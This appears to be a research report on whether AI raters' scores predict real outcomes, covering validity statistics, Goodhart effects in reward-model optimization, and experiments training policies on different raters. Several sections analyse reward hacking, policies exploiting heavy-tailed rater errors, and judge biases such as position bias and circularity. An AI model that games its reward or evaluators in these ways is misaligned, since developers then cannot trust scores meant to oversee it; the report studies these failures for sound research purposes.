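# Criterion Validity of AI Raters: Do Their Scores Predict Later Outcomes?

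## What it means to test a rater against outcomes

Suppose a language model reads a teacher's plan for becoming an accountant and scores it 9 out of 10. The teacher follows the plan, and a year later she either works as an accountant or doesn't. We can learn very little from one case, but with a few hundred, each with a score at the start and an outcome at the end, we can check whether plans that scored 9 succeeded more often than plans that scored 5. Psychologists who study tests use the term "criterion validity" for how well a score predicts an outcome, called the criterion, that someone has measured independently of the score.

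In this report, a rater is any model that scores or ranks outputs. Most raters are either reward models or LLM judges. Developers train a reward model to give answers numerical scores, which they then use to train another model. An LLM judge is a general large language model (LLM) that applies criteria listed in its prompt to output from another source. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of judges for an AI dental hygiene coach, gives the usual reasons for using them, which are that they cost less than human graders and work faster.

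Raters most directly shape the policy, the model that writes the answers, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better answer from each pair, developers fit a reward model to those choices, and then they train the policy to score highly under the reward model. If the scores don't track anything people care about, training raises them by making the policy better at the wrong thing.

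### Agreement and reliability

Most people who check a rater compare its scores with reference labels, usually human ones, and don't test them against outcomes. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, reviewed how practitioners set up LLM judges and found that they typically finish by correlating the judge's scores with a reference metric they have chosen, which covers only one aspect of validity. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes a fairly strict version of this check. A judge must first reach a correlation of at least 0.80 with the consensus of human graders. Its average Cohen's kappa must then fall within one standard deviation of the human average, which was 0.801.

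Cohen's kappa measures agreement after taking out what two raters would reach by luck. If p_o is the share of items on which they agree, and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each uses each label, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Two raters who each prefer the first answer half the time would agree on 50% of pairs by luck, so 85% agreement between them gives a kappa of 0.70. The drop can be larger in practice. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot answers with expert human votes, and found that 85% agreement there corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Some of that gap probably comes from ties, since the percentage leaves out the pairs on which the human voter saw no winner.

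A high kappa shows only that a rater's verdicts match the labellers'. If the labellers had no idea which career plans would work, even a perfect match with them doesn't show that the rater knows. Labels can also reflect superficial features of the answers. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took five public sets of labels and found that simple predictors that used only the answers' surface form reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench.

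Reliability is separate from validity. It measures how consistently a rater scores the same work, as the share of the variation in scores that would recur on a second measurement. A very reliable rater can still make the same error every time. In tests by Norman and colleagues, two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their own verdicts with a reliability above 0.95, but the order of the answers strongly influenced those verdicts. Qwen 3 8B favored one position in about 69% of comparisons, although every answer appeared in both positions.

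Criterion validity is predictive when the criterion comes after the score, as with the teacher. It is concurrent when both come at about the same time, as when a user clicks thumbs-up on an answer a judge has just scored. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists predictive validity among seven dimensions of validity that apply to LLM judges. For AI evaluation in general, Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, reduces predictive validity to whether a score predicts performance in real-world deployment.

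Schmitt, Gooding and colleagues (1984) found in *Metaanalyses of Validity Studies Published Between 1964 and 1982* that concurrent and predictive studies of hiring tests gave roughly equal results, even though predictive studies measure the outcome later. This may not hold for AI raters, because a shorter wait there usually also means measuring a different outcome, such as whether the teacher liked the plan instead of whether she got the job.

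### The validity coefficient, and what noise does to it

The standard summary of such a study is the validity coefficient, the correlation between the ratings and the criterion. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), a report on job performance in the US military, gives an invented example with 400 people and a coefficient of 0.40, which it describes as not unusual. In the example, 47 of the 100 people with low test scores turn out to be unacceptable at the job, compared with 2 of the 100 with high scores. Only 15 of those high scorers turn out to be superior, so the test in this example is much better at screening out unacceptable performers than at identifying superior ones.

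A correlation ignores the level of the scores. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, give the example of a worker with paralegal experience who rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, where 7 or more means usable as it stands. A judge rates the same summaries 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, but the worker would accept three summaries and the judge none. Across the 33 judge set-ups they compared, the share of responses that counted as acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for workers with experience in the occupation. A high correlation is therefore a reason to trust a rater's choice between two plans, but not to assume that a score of 9 out of 10 means "good enough".

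Noise in either measurement pulls the coefficient towards zero, an effect known as attenuation. Charles Spearman worked out the size of it in 1904:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of outcome)

Suppose the true correlation between a rater's scores and the success of career plans is 0.5. The rater is very consistent, with a reliability of 0.9, but the outcome has a reliability of only 0.4 because a hiring freeze or a sick parent can make a good plan fail. The study will on average show a correlation of 0.5 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.30. A perfectly consistent rater would raise that to only 0.32, while an outcome reliability of 0.9 would raise it to 0.45, so effort is better spent on making the outcome more reliable.

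The same formula limits how strongly any rater's scores can correlate with an outcome. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), people rated how 25 models behave on five traits. The reliability of those ratings ranged from 0.31 to 0.62, so nothing could correlate with them at more than about 0.55 to 0.78. In Lyu and Thompson's data, the average worker rating for an occupation had an estimated reliability of 0.093, which limits correlations to about 0.30. Even a correlation of 0.25 would be close to the best possible there.

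The true correlation can be estimated by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This requires, among other things, independent errors in the two measurements and reliabilities clearly above zero. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, applied this correction to two measures of how hard an image is for a model to learn, separately for each of 100 classes of images. Some of the estimated reliabilities were near or below zero, and the corrected correlations exceeded 1 in magnitude in 70 of the classes, with the largest about 24,000. They recommend correcting only when both reliabilities pass a significance test, and then using the reliabilities' upper confidence bounds in the division, which keeps the correction small.

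A subtler mistake is to use a reliability that describes something other than the rater. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists. (Classical test theory is the body of statistics that grew out of Spearman's work.) Zhu had constructed the answers, so every point had a known correct verdict. KR-20, a reliability statistic that measures how consistently the checklist points rank the answers, was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, which contain no errors. The 0.52 therefore mostly reflects the set of answers and should not be taken for the judge's reliability. The judge's total scores correlated at 0.92 with the correct totals, and correcting that correlation with 0.52 as the judge's reliability would raise it to 1.27, above the maximum possible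 value of 1.

Zhu held the judge's error rate at 4.72% in simulations and moved the same statistic from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing how much the answers differed. Clustered errors can also raise it, so a judge may look more reliable because it repeats a mistake throughout an answer. Zhu concludes that any claim about the judge itself requires either correct labels or a design that varies the judge, for example by rewording its instructions.

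It is fair to correct a validity estimate for noise in the outcome, such as the effect of a hiring freeze, because that noise has nothing to do with the rater's quality. If the estimate is also corrected for noise in the ratings, it describes a hypothetical noise-free rater rather than the one being tested.

### Narrow samples

The change from 0.01 to 0.68 is an example of range restriction, in which correlations change, and usually fall, when a study covers only a narrow, preselected group. Someone might validate the career rater on a mixture of terrible and excellent plans, then use it to choose among five competent plans from the same strong policy. If the competent plans' scores are half as spread out, a correlation of 0.5 falls to about 0.28, assuming a straight-line relationship with even scatter.

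*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) notes that LLM judges and human assessors often agree well on how to rank search systems, but that the comparisons tend to include dozens of systems of very different quality. Adding more such systems can raise the correlation even if the judge cannot separate the top contenders. In the paper's experiments, LLM judges had limited ability to detect small but statistically significant differences. Narrowing the comparison to answers to the same prompt can also lower the correlation. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), one judge's correlation fell from 0.47 across all answers to 0.27 within a prompt.

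Both figures in such a pair are correct, but they suit different purposes. The correlation across the wide group is more useful for filtering out bad answers, and the correlation within the narrow group is more useful for picking the best of several good ones. In hiring studies, too, correlations were lower when the employer had already used the test to decide whom to hire.

### The criterion problem

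Personnel psychologists learned early that outcome measures have worse faults than noise. The National Research Council describes the best-known case, from the Second World War. The US Army Air Forces tested a control group of 1,311 applicants and sent them all into pilot training regardless of their scores. Everyone in the lowest of nine score bands failed to finish, compared with 23.9% in the top band. Then Navy psychologists under Captain John Jenkins asked 2,872 experienced combat pilots in the Pacific to name two men they would want to fly with and two they would not. None of the tests designed to predict training success predicted these nominations to any marked degree.

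Some of that collapse is probably due to range restriction, since men had to get through selection and training before they reached combat, and nominations by comrades are noisy. Still, the tests were well regarded because they predicted an outcome that was easy to collect, and nobody had shown that it represented the outcome the Navy wanted. Jenkins remarked that hundreds of articles published from 1920 to 1940 dealt with building predictors and almost none with the criteria. Two decades later Rains Wallace complained that his colleagues were still concentrating "on criteria that are predictable rather than appropriate". The outcome measure is often the weakest part of a validation study, a difficulty known as the criterion problem. In 1949 the psychologist R. L. Thorndike had used the term "ultimate criterion" for the complete final goal of a selection programme, which every measure that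 anyone can collect only approximates.

*Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), takes its list of criterion faults from a 1950 paper by Brogden and Taylor. One of the two that matter most for AI raters is criterion contamination, in which something extraneous gets into the outcome measure. It does the most damage when the outcome shares biases with the ratings it is supposed to check. SIOP's example is a supervisor who learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and then rates the employee's decisions more highly because of it.

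The supervisor of an AI rater is often another model with similar habits. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that when a judge grades other models by its own answers, it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. This inflates the measured accuracy of models weaker than the judge. Balog and colleagues found that LLM judges favour search systems built on LLMs. An LLM evaluator's output can also influence the design or training of the system it evaluates, so that the system's scores rise without a matching gain for users. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) calls this circularity.

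Contreras found that models' questionnaire answers about their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with LLM judges' scores of their behaviour, but at only 0.18 with human ratings of the same behaviour. Anyone using the judges as the criterion would have concluded that the questionnaire works. Contreras treats the result as suggestive because the sample was only 25 models and the difference only just reached significance (p = 0.04). This kind of contamination is more dangerous than noise because the shared bias makes a rater look better than it is, while noise makes it look worse.

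Criterion deficiency is the opposite fault, in which the outcome measure misses part of what matters. If the career study records only salary after a year, a rater that favours the best-paid job will look valid even if half the people who took its top-rated advice hate their work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of a version specific to AI, in which the outcome covers only the part of performance that the AI makes easier. An outcome that looks objective can also be deficient. Caban cites an audit of benchmarks for AI agents in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks.

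### How real is the criterion?

Since the outcome is so often the weak part, the first thing to ask of any validation study is what it used as the criterion. From least real to most real, the options are roughly these:

1. Another model's score. It is cheap and available in any quantity, and many experiments treat it as the truth under the name of a reference reward. It is also the criterion most exposed to contamination.
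2. Human votes. People read the answers and say which they prefer. Their judgement doesn't come from a model, but they vote on how an answer looks before anyone has acted on it.
3. Measured user behaviour, such as whether people come back or finish the task they started. These are real actions, though usually a surrogate, meaning an early measurement that stands in for a slower outcome.
4. What finally happened in people's lives or work: the teacher has the job, or the research idea held up when someone carried it out. This comes closest to Thorndike's ultimate criterion, and it may arrive too late to help with the decision at hand.

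The order is approximate. An expert's careful vote can be a better guide than a click, and even a final outcome can be an incomplete measure if the study records only part of it.

Coefficients from different levels of the scale are not directly comparable. A correlation of 0.8 with another model's score may largely reflect biases the two models share. Because life outcomes are noisy, a correlation of 0.2 with what happened a year later may understate the true relationship. If the outcome has a reliability of 0.1 and the ratings 0.9, correcting for measurement error raises an observed correlation of 0.2 to about 0.67, although the correction is not very trustworthy when reliability is that low.

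## Why a rater that ranks answers correctly can still train a poor model

A validation study tests a rater on a fixed set of answers. A developer who uses the same rater for training or selection favors the answers it scores highest, and the rater's mistakes are more common among those answers. During training, the model's answers also change with every update. Theorists have identified several ways a rater with good or even perfect ranking accuracy (the share of answer pairs it puts in the right order) can still produce a poor model.

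### Picking the highest score

The simplest case is best-of-n sampling, where the policy writes n answers to one prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Given 16 answers, a perfect rater would pick one whose true quality is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the policy's mean. The noisy scores have a variance of 2, so the highest of the 16 scores is on average 1.77 × √2 = 2.50.

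Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of that is real. When both averages are zero,

expected true quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

Here the fraction is one half, so the chosen answer has an expected true quality of 1.25 and the other 1.25 points of its score are luck. This shortfall is called regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

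The validity coefficient in this example is 0.71, and 0.71 × 1.77 gives the same 1.25. If the noise is normal, ranking accuracy provides the same information as the coefficient. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) derived the relationship between accuracy and the real share of the score in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. When the real part of the score and the noise have equal variances, accuracy is 75%. If all raters erred in this way, a developer would need to know only their accuracy.

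With this kind of noise, choosing from more answers also never lowers expected quality. With 1,000 answers instead of 16, the winner's expected score is about 4.58 and its expected quality about 2.29. The gap between the two is wider than with 16 answers, but the expected quality is still higher. Gao and colleagues point out that if this were the only kind of noise, true quality could only rise with the score, but in their experiments it rose and later fell. They attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes the answers outside the range covered by the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

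The toy model describes the rising part of the curve surprisingly well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyses the problem of choosing among answers whose quality is normally distributed, using a limited number of pairwise comparisons. It measures optimization by KL divergence (K), a standard measure of how far a policy's distribution over answers has moved from its starting point. The gain in quality, in standard deviations, cannot exceed √(2K). Best-of-16 has a K of about 1.84, which allows a gain of at most 1.92, so the perfect rater's 1.77 is close to the limit.

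The number of comparisons used to train a reward model sets a second limit on the gain it can produce. This limit grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and this curve explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gain. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several settings. The reference reward was a larger reward model's score, not human judgement.

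### Errors with heavy tails

Normally distributed noise hardly ever produces an enormous error. The results are very different when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as they get larger.

Suppose the rater in the example also wrongly adds a bonus of at least 50 points to one answer in 100, regardless of quality, and that bonuses twice as large are four times as rare. A test on answer pairs would barely detect this fault, since ranking accuracy falls only from 75% to 74.5%. But the rater picks such an answer whenever a batch contains one, and these answers are only average in quality. With 16 answers, the expected quality of the winner falls from 1.25 to about 1.06. With 100 answers, nearly two batches in three contain a bonus, and the winner's expected quality is about 0.65. With 1,000 answers it is about zero, which is no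 better than picking an answer at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a rater's errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the expected quality of answers scoring above a threshold returns to the average as the threshold rises. If the errors instead have a light enough tail, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit.

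Developers usually guard against scoring errors by adding a penalty to the training objective for KL divergence from the original model. Kwa and colleagues showed that when scores are heavy-tailed, a model can raise its average score a lot while incurring little penalty. If one in a billion of the original model's answers gets a mistaken score of 1,000, a model trained to write such answers once in 100 tries raises its average score by 10 points, at a KL divergence of only about 0.15. If one answer in 10^18 gets a mistaken score of a million, a model can gain the same 10 points by writing those once in 100,000 tries, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003. All of the gain in both cases comes from scoring errors. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.15 could raise the average by at most 0.55 points.

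The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might never find them. Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of heavy tails in the reward models they tested. They used two open models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, to score 30,000 random strings of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and 16,000 responses from a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though one was ambiguous. They then searched for strings with extreme scores. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a divergence above 13 and gain less than 0.03 points.

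Light tails are only reassuring if the errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are. In their counterexample, the rater makes no mistakes on answers whose quality is more than one standard deviation from average, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of middling ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, yet very high scores nearly always go to middling answers, because noise can raise only their scores. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence explains why quality fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. If so, it matters which answers a rater misjudges, and an overall accuracy figure doesn't show this.

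### Scores that are too close together

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a rater that ranks every pair of answers correctly can train a poor model.

Their argument concerns policy gradient methods, the usual way of training a policy on a rater's scores. The policy writes answers, the rater scores them, and an update makes the answers that beat the policy's average more likely. Internally, the policy has a number called a logit for each option, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In the simplest version, with one separate logit for each complete answer,

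rate of change of an answer's logit = probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

If all the likely answers score close to the average, training changes the policy little. Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores over answers drawn from the current policy to a given prompt. Reward variance equals half the expected squared difference between the scores of two such answers, while accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher.

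Suppose two raters both rank three answers correctly. One scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the other 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. If the policy writes each answer a third of the time, the reward variance is about 0.107 with the first rater and 0.000067 with the second, which is 1,600 times smaller. The second rater's scores are 40 times closer to their average, so in the simple version of training, the policy follows the same path at a fortieth of the speed.

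The main theorem covers ordinary language models, which choose each token by softmax. The time that training needs to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance under the starting policy)^(−1/3)

This holds for both the true reward and the rater's own scores, however accurate the rater is. For the two raters above, the guaranteed minimum time differs by a factor of about 12. To prove the minimum, Razin and colleagues had to rule out a slow start followed by rapid improvement. They showed that when the variance is low, both the slope of the training objective and its higher derivatives are small, so the slope cannot steepen quickly.

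A learning rate 40 times higher would make up for the second rater's narrower scores in this example, and Razin and colleagues put all raters on a common scale before comparing them. This works less well when a rater spreads its scores widely in general but bunches them together on the answers this particular policy writes, or on some prompts and not others, because the same learning rate applies to all prompts and answers.

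A KL penalty can also turn the delay into a permanent difference. With a penalty of weight λ, training ideally ends with each answer's starting probability multiplied by exp(score/λ) and the results rescaled to sum to 1. With λ = 0.1, the first rater raises the best answer's probability from 33% to 98%, while the second raises it only to 37%, however long training runs.

The reward variance depends on which answers the policy writes, so the best rater differs from one policy to another. Suppose a rater of career plans gives 0.1 to any plan for becoming an accountant that leaves out the required exams, and 0.8 to every other plan. For a weak policy that forgets the exams half the time, the reward variance is 0.12. For a strong policy that forgets them once in 100 plans, it is 0.005, and the policy can learn almost nothing more from this rater. It would learn more from a rater that distinguished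 good complete plans from dull ones. Razin and colleagues proved an extreme form of this result. For some pairs of raters and pairs of policy families, each rater trains a different family quickly, while the other rater takes arbitrarily long to train that family.

They also proved that training with a perfectly accurate rater can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets nearly every pair wrong. The inaccurate rater in the proof gives a high score to one good answer and may rank all the others in reverse order. If it does, its accuracy with 1,000 possible answers is at most 0.2%, but the policy still quickly learns to write the good answer if it already writes it occasionally.

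At almost any level of accuracy, some raters train a model quickly and others slowly, so an accurate rater isn't necessarily a poor one to train with. Accuracy also matters more as training goes on, because the policy has more time to exploit an inaccurate rater's mistakes. In best-of-n sampling, the spacing of the scores makes no difference because the developer uses only their order. A perfectly accurate rater is always the best choice there, and the two raters above would pick the same answer every time.

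### What GRPO changes

Many developers now train with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which rescales the scores. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) adds a small constant to the standard deviation. For the three answers above, the first rater's scores become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and so do the second rater's unless the constant is large enough to matter. The difference in speed disappears, even if the rater bunches its scores on only some prompts.

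*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that with groups of two, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the scores keeps only the sign of the difference between them. This helps when the rater always ranks answers correctly, because errors in the size of the difference then have no effect.

But the division also magnifies noise. Suppose each score carries random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. For the first rater, whose neighbouring answers are 0.4 apart, this makes no difference. For the second, with gaps of 0.01, the noise reverses the order of two neighbouring answers about 36% of the time, and after the division a reversed pair pushes the policy as hard as a correct one. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower limit on the error in the normalized update, which grows in inverse proportion to the reward variance. So low variance still harms training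 under GRPO, but by making it erratic rather than slow.

How much this matters in practice seems to depend on the rater. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division improved results when the scores were noisy and closely spaced, and had little effect when they were sparse and free of noise. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge and Liang, 2026) proved that under mild conditions the division speeds up training by adapting the step size to each prompt, though in its tests the different kinds of normalization became statistically indistinguishable for models of 7 billion parameters. The original argument about slow training applies unchanged to developers who use Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group average but skips the division (*Noise-corrected GRPO*, 2025).

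### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

Ranking accuracy counts every reversed pair as equally bad. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) classified errors as harmful, benign or beneficial according to their effect on the policy during training. Most of their results follow from the same equation for the logits, in which an answer's logit rises in proportion to its probability and to how far its score exceeds the average.

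Two kinds of rater error hardly affect training. The first is an error in how far an answer scores below the policy's average. Training already makes such an answer less likely, so it makes little difference whether a bad answer gets −0.5 or −1. The exception is the best answer, which should never score below the average. The second is an error on an improbable answer, which is mostly harmless because each answer's influence on training is weighted by its probability. Shang and colleagues proved that two raters produce nearly the same policy if they differ only on sufficiently improbable answers. However, the probability threshold shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so the guarantee is weak for long runs. The proof also assumes scores between −1 and 1, so it doesn't cover the heavy-tailed case, where rare answers wreck a policy because their scores have no upper limit.

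A rater can harm training through the familiar problem of reward hacking, where it scores a bad answer above the best one and the policy learns to produce the bad answer. A less obvious error is giving a middling score to a bad but common answer. The policy may then keep producing that answer for a long time, even though the rater scores the best answer higher.

The same mechanism makes some rater errors beneficial. Suppose a policy can write only three answers. The correct scores are 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for a bad one, as in a simulation by Shang and colleagues. The starting probabilities are invented for this example. The table shows how fast each logit initially changes under the correct scores and under a rater that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1.

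| Answer | Starting probability | Correct score | Change in logit | Score with the error | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1% | 1 | +0.003 | 1 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | 93% | 0.8 | +0.099 | −1 | −0.019 |
| Bad | 6% | −1 | −0.102 | −1 | −0.001 |

With the correct scores, the mediocre answer gains probability 32 times as fast as the best one because the policy writes it so often. The best answer's probability at first falls to below 0.2%. By then the policy writes the mediocre answer nearly every time and the average score is close to 0.8, so further training changes the policy very slowly. With the wrong scores, only the best answer gains probability. Training the policy to write the best answer 90% of the time takes roughly 100 times as long with the correct scores as with the wrong ones.

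Shang and colleagues proved that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. If p is the best answer's starting probability, the training time grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13) with the correct scores and at most as fast as 1/p with the error. Making the best answer a million times rarer therefore increases the guaranteed ratio of the two times by a factor of only about 3, though the actual ratio can grow much faster.

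Reward variance doesn't explain this result. In the example, the variance under the starting policy is 0.18 with the correct scores and 0.04 with the error, so a developer who chose between the two raters by either variance or accuracy would pick the slower one. The variance under the correct scores collapses later, once the policy has settled on the mediocre answer.

The proofs rest on strong simplifications. They assume a linear softmax policy, in which each answer's logit is a weighted sum of its fixed features. They also assume a single prompt and updates that use the exact gradient, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a sample of answers. The result about mediocre answers assumes at first that answers share no features, so that raising one answer's logit doesn't raise another's, but real answers do share features. If a mediocre career plan has much in common with the best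 one, learning to write it may help the model learn to write the best one, and Shang and colleagues show that underrating it can then be a mistake. If the two plans' features conflict, the delay gets worse.

Researchers found some support for this in a real network when they used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to satisfy two constraints at once. One constraint, for example, was to begin the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start of training, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only fully correct answers could teach it both. But in some other cases, half credit worked and rewarding only fully correct answers failed.

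### What the theory predicts for experiments

If these arguments are right, a rater's accuracy should only loosely predict the quality of the policy trained on it, and raters of similar accuracy should produce policies of very different quality. Accuracy should predict best-of-n results better than policy gradient results, since best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Which raters train the best policies should depend on the starting policy. It may also depend on the length of training, because a rater with well-separated scores improves the policy faster at first, while an accurate one is safer later on.

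Considering reward variance along with accuracy should improve the prediction, but the example with the mediocre answer suggests that no measurement taken only at the start of training will be enough. Shang and colleagues corrected ranking accuracy for harmless errors, which usually raised its correlation with policy improvement, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

When a rater is used for training, its criterion validity also depends on the policy and the training method. A study might find that a reward model's scores predict good results for a small policy after one pass through the prompts. A developer who wants to train a stronger policy for ten passes, or to switch from policy gradient to best-of-n, would need to validate the reward model again.

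## Experiments that train models on different raters and measure the result

To test these predictions, researchers train copies of one policy, each with a different rater. They keep the prompts and training recipe the same, so the finished policies should differ only because of the raters and chance. They then measure how good each policy is and check whether the raters with the highest accuracy on a benchmark (a fixed set of test items) produced the best policies.

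Each rater is one data point in these studies, no matter how many prompts or votes are used to measure it, and each data point requires a training run. Estimating a correlation of 0.5 to within 0.1 would take about 220 raters. Most of the studies below trained policies on between 4 and 17, so even the first decimal place of a reported correlation may be wrong.

### The first experiments

Gao and colleagues set the pattern in 2022. They treated one large reward model as the truth, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and then optimized policies against the smaller ones while tracking the true score. They measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and found that two simple curves fitted the gain in the true score:

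best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon the rater's errors overtake the gains. Both depend on the reward model. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain under best-of-n peaks at d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers, and falls to zero by d = 4. Two raters with the same α but different β would look equally good after light optimization but very different after heavy optimization, and a single accuracy figure can't show this difference.

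Wen and colleagues tested accuracy itself. They built ten reward models from Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and made them differ by randomly flipping a different share of the labels in each one's training data. Each of the ten then took a turn as the reference reward while the other nine served as raters, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing they calculated how much of the possible improvement the rater had delivered:

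share of gain = (score after training on the rater − starting score) / (score after training on the reference − starting score)

All three scores come from the reference. If training on the reference raises the score from 1 to 3, and training on the rater raises it from 1 to 2, then training on the rater achieves half the gain.

Rater accuracy correlated with this share at 0.75 when the policy used best-of-n and at 0.64 when it used PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, mainly because training on raters of similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality. Under PPO, training on the most accurate of the nine raters typically produced roughly the second-best policy.

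These conditions were favourable for accuracy because random label flips make a rater noisier without biasing it towards, say, long answers, while reward models from different developers differ in such biases. The 90 pairings also come from only ten models, so they provide much less information than 90 separate experiments would.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that policies trained with moderately accurate raters performed better than those trained with the most accurate ones. They used PPO to train T5, an older family of small language models from Google, to answer factual questions. The raters were reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, saved at different points in their training. The factuality raters ranged from 64% to 77% accurate.

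The result is hard to interpret because the criterion was barely more accurate than the best raters it was supposed to rank. The criterion was the scores that three other reward models gave the finished policies. Those models were 77.8% accurate for factuality, 69.6% for relevance and 70.9% for completeness, while the best raters under test reached 77%, 69% and 70%. Chen and colleagues also looked for the highest point on a surface plotted over accuracy and training time, and noisy measurements can easily put that point somewhere in the middle by chance.

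The argument about reward variance may still have some merit. For relevance and completeness, the raters that trained the best T5-small policies gave more variable scores than the most accurate raters did, which is consistent with the argument, but for factuality the opposite was true.

### Nine raters and 12,190 human votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the most informative of these experiments, despite its age, because it used human votes as the criterion. The policy, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored all 128,000 answers. Of the prompts, 7,000 came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

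Frick and colleagues used each rater's top-ranked answer to a prompt as the "chosen" answer. For the "rejected" answer, they drew a rank at random and took the answer at that rank from each of the nine raters' rankings. They then trained one policy per rater with DPO (direct preference optimization), which uses a fixed set of such pairs to make chosen answers more likely than rejected ones, without having the policy generate new answers during training.

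Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the nine policies with one another and with three unmodified Llama models, without knowing which was which. They cast 12,190 votes. The resulting scores ran from 1172 to 1216, with a margin of error of about 10 points each way. A gap of 44 points means the best policy should beat the worst in about 56% of comparisons.

Llama 3.1 8B scored 1178 without this training. Four of the nine policies scored slightly lower, though within the margin of error, so nearly half of these popular, highly ranked reward models led to no improvement that voters could detect. The largest reward model, Nemotron-4-340B, produced the lowest-scoring policy.

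Frick and colleagues measured the raters in many ways to find out what would have predicted these results. The best predictor was accuracy on 16,038 earlier Arena votes about answers from 20 other models. This accuracy correlated with the final scores at about 0.77, and the two most accurate of the nine raters produced the two best policies.

How well a rater ranked the 20 models overall predicted almost nothing about the results of training on its scores. The most accurate rater, Athene-RM-70B, agreed with only 66.6% of individual votes, yet its ranking of the models correlated at 0.93 with the ranking from the votes. Many of a rater's mistakes cancel out over hundreds of comparisons per model. But the policy learns from each pair separately during training, so being right on average helps little.

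### How much weight the 0.77 can bear

The usual way to put an interval around a correlation is to convert it to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(number of cases − 3)

For r = 0.77 and nine raters, Fisher's z is 1.02, with a standard error of 0.41. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.22 to 1.82, which corresponds to correlations from 0.22 to 0.95, so accuracy might be an excellent predictor or a rather poor one.

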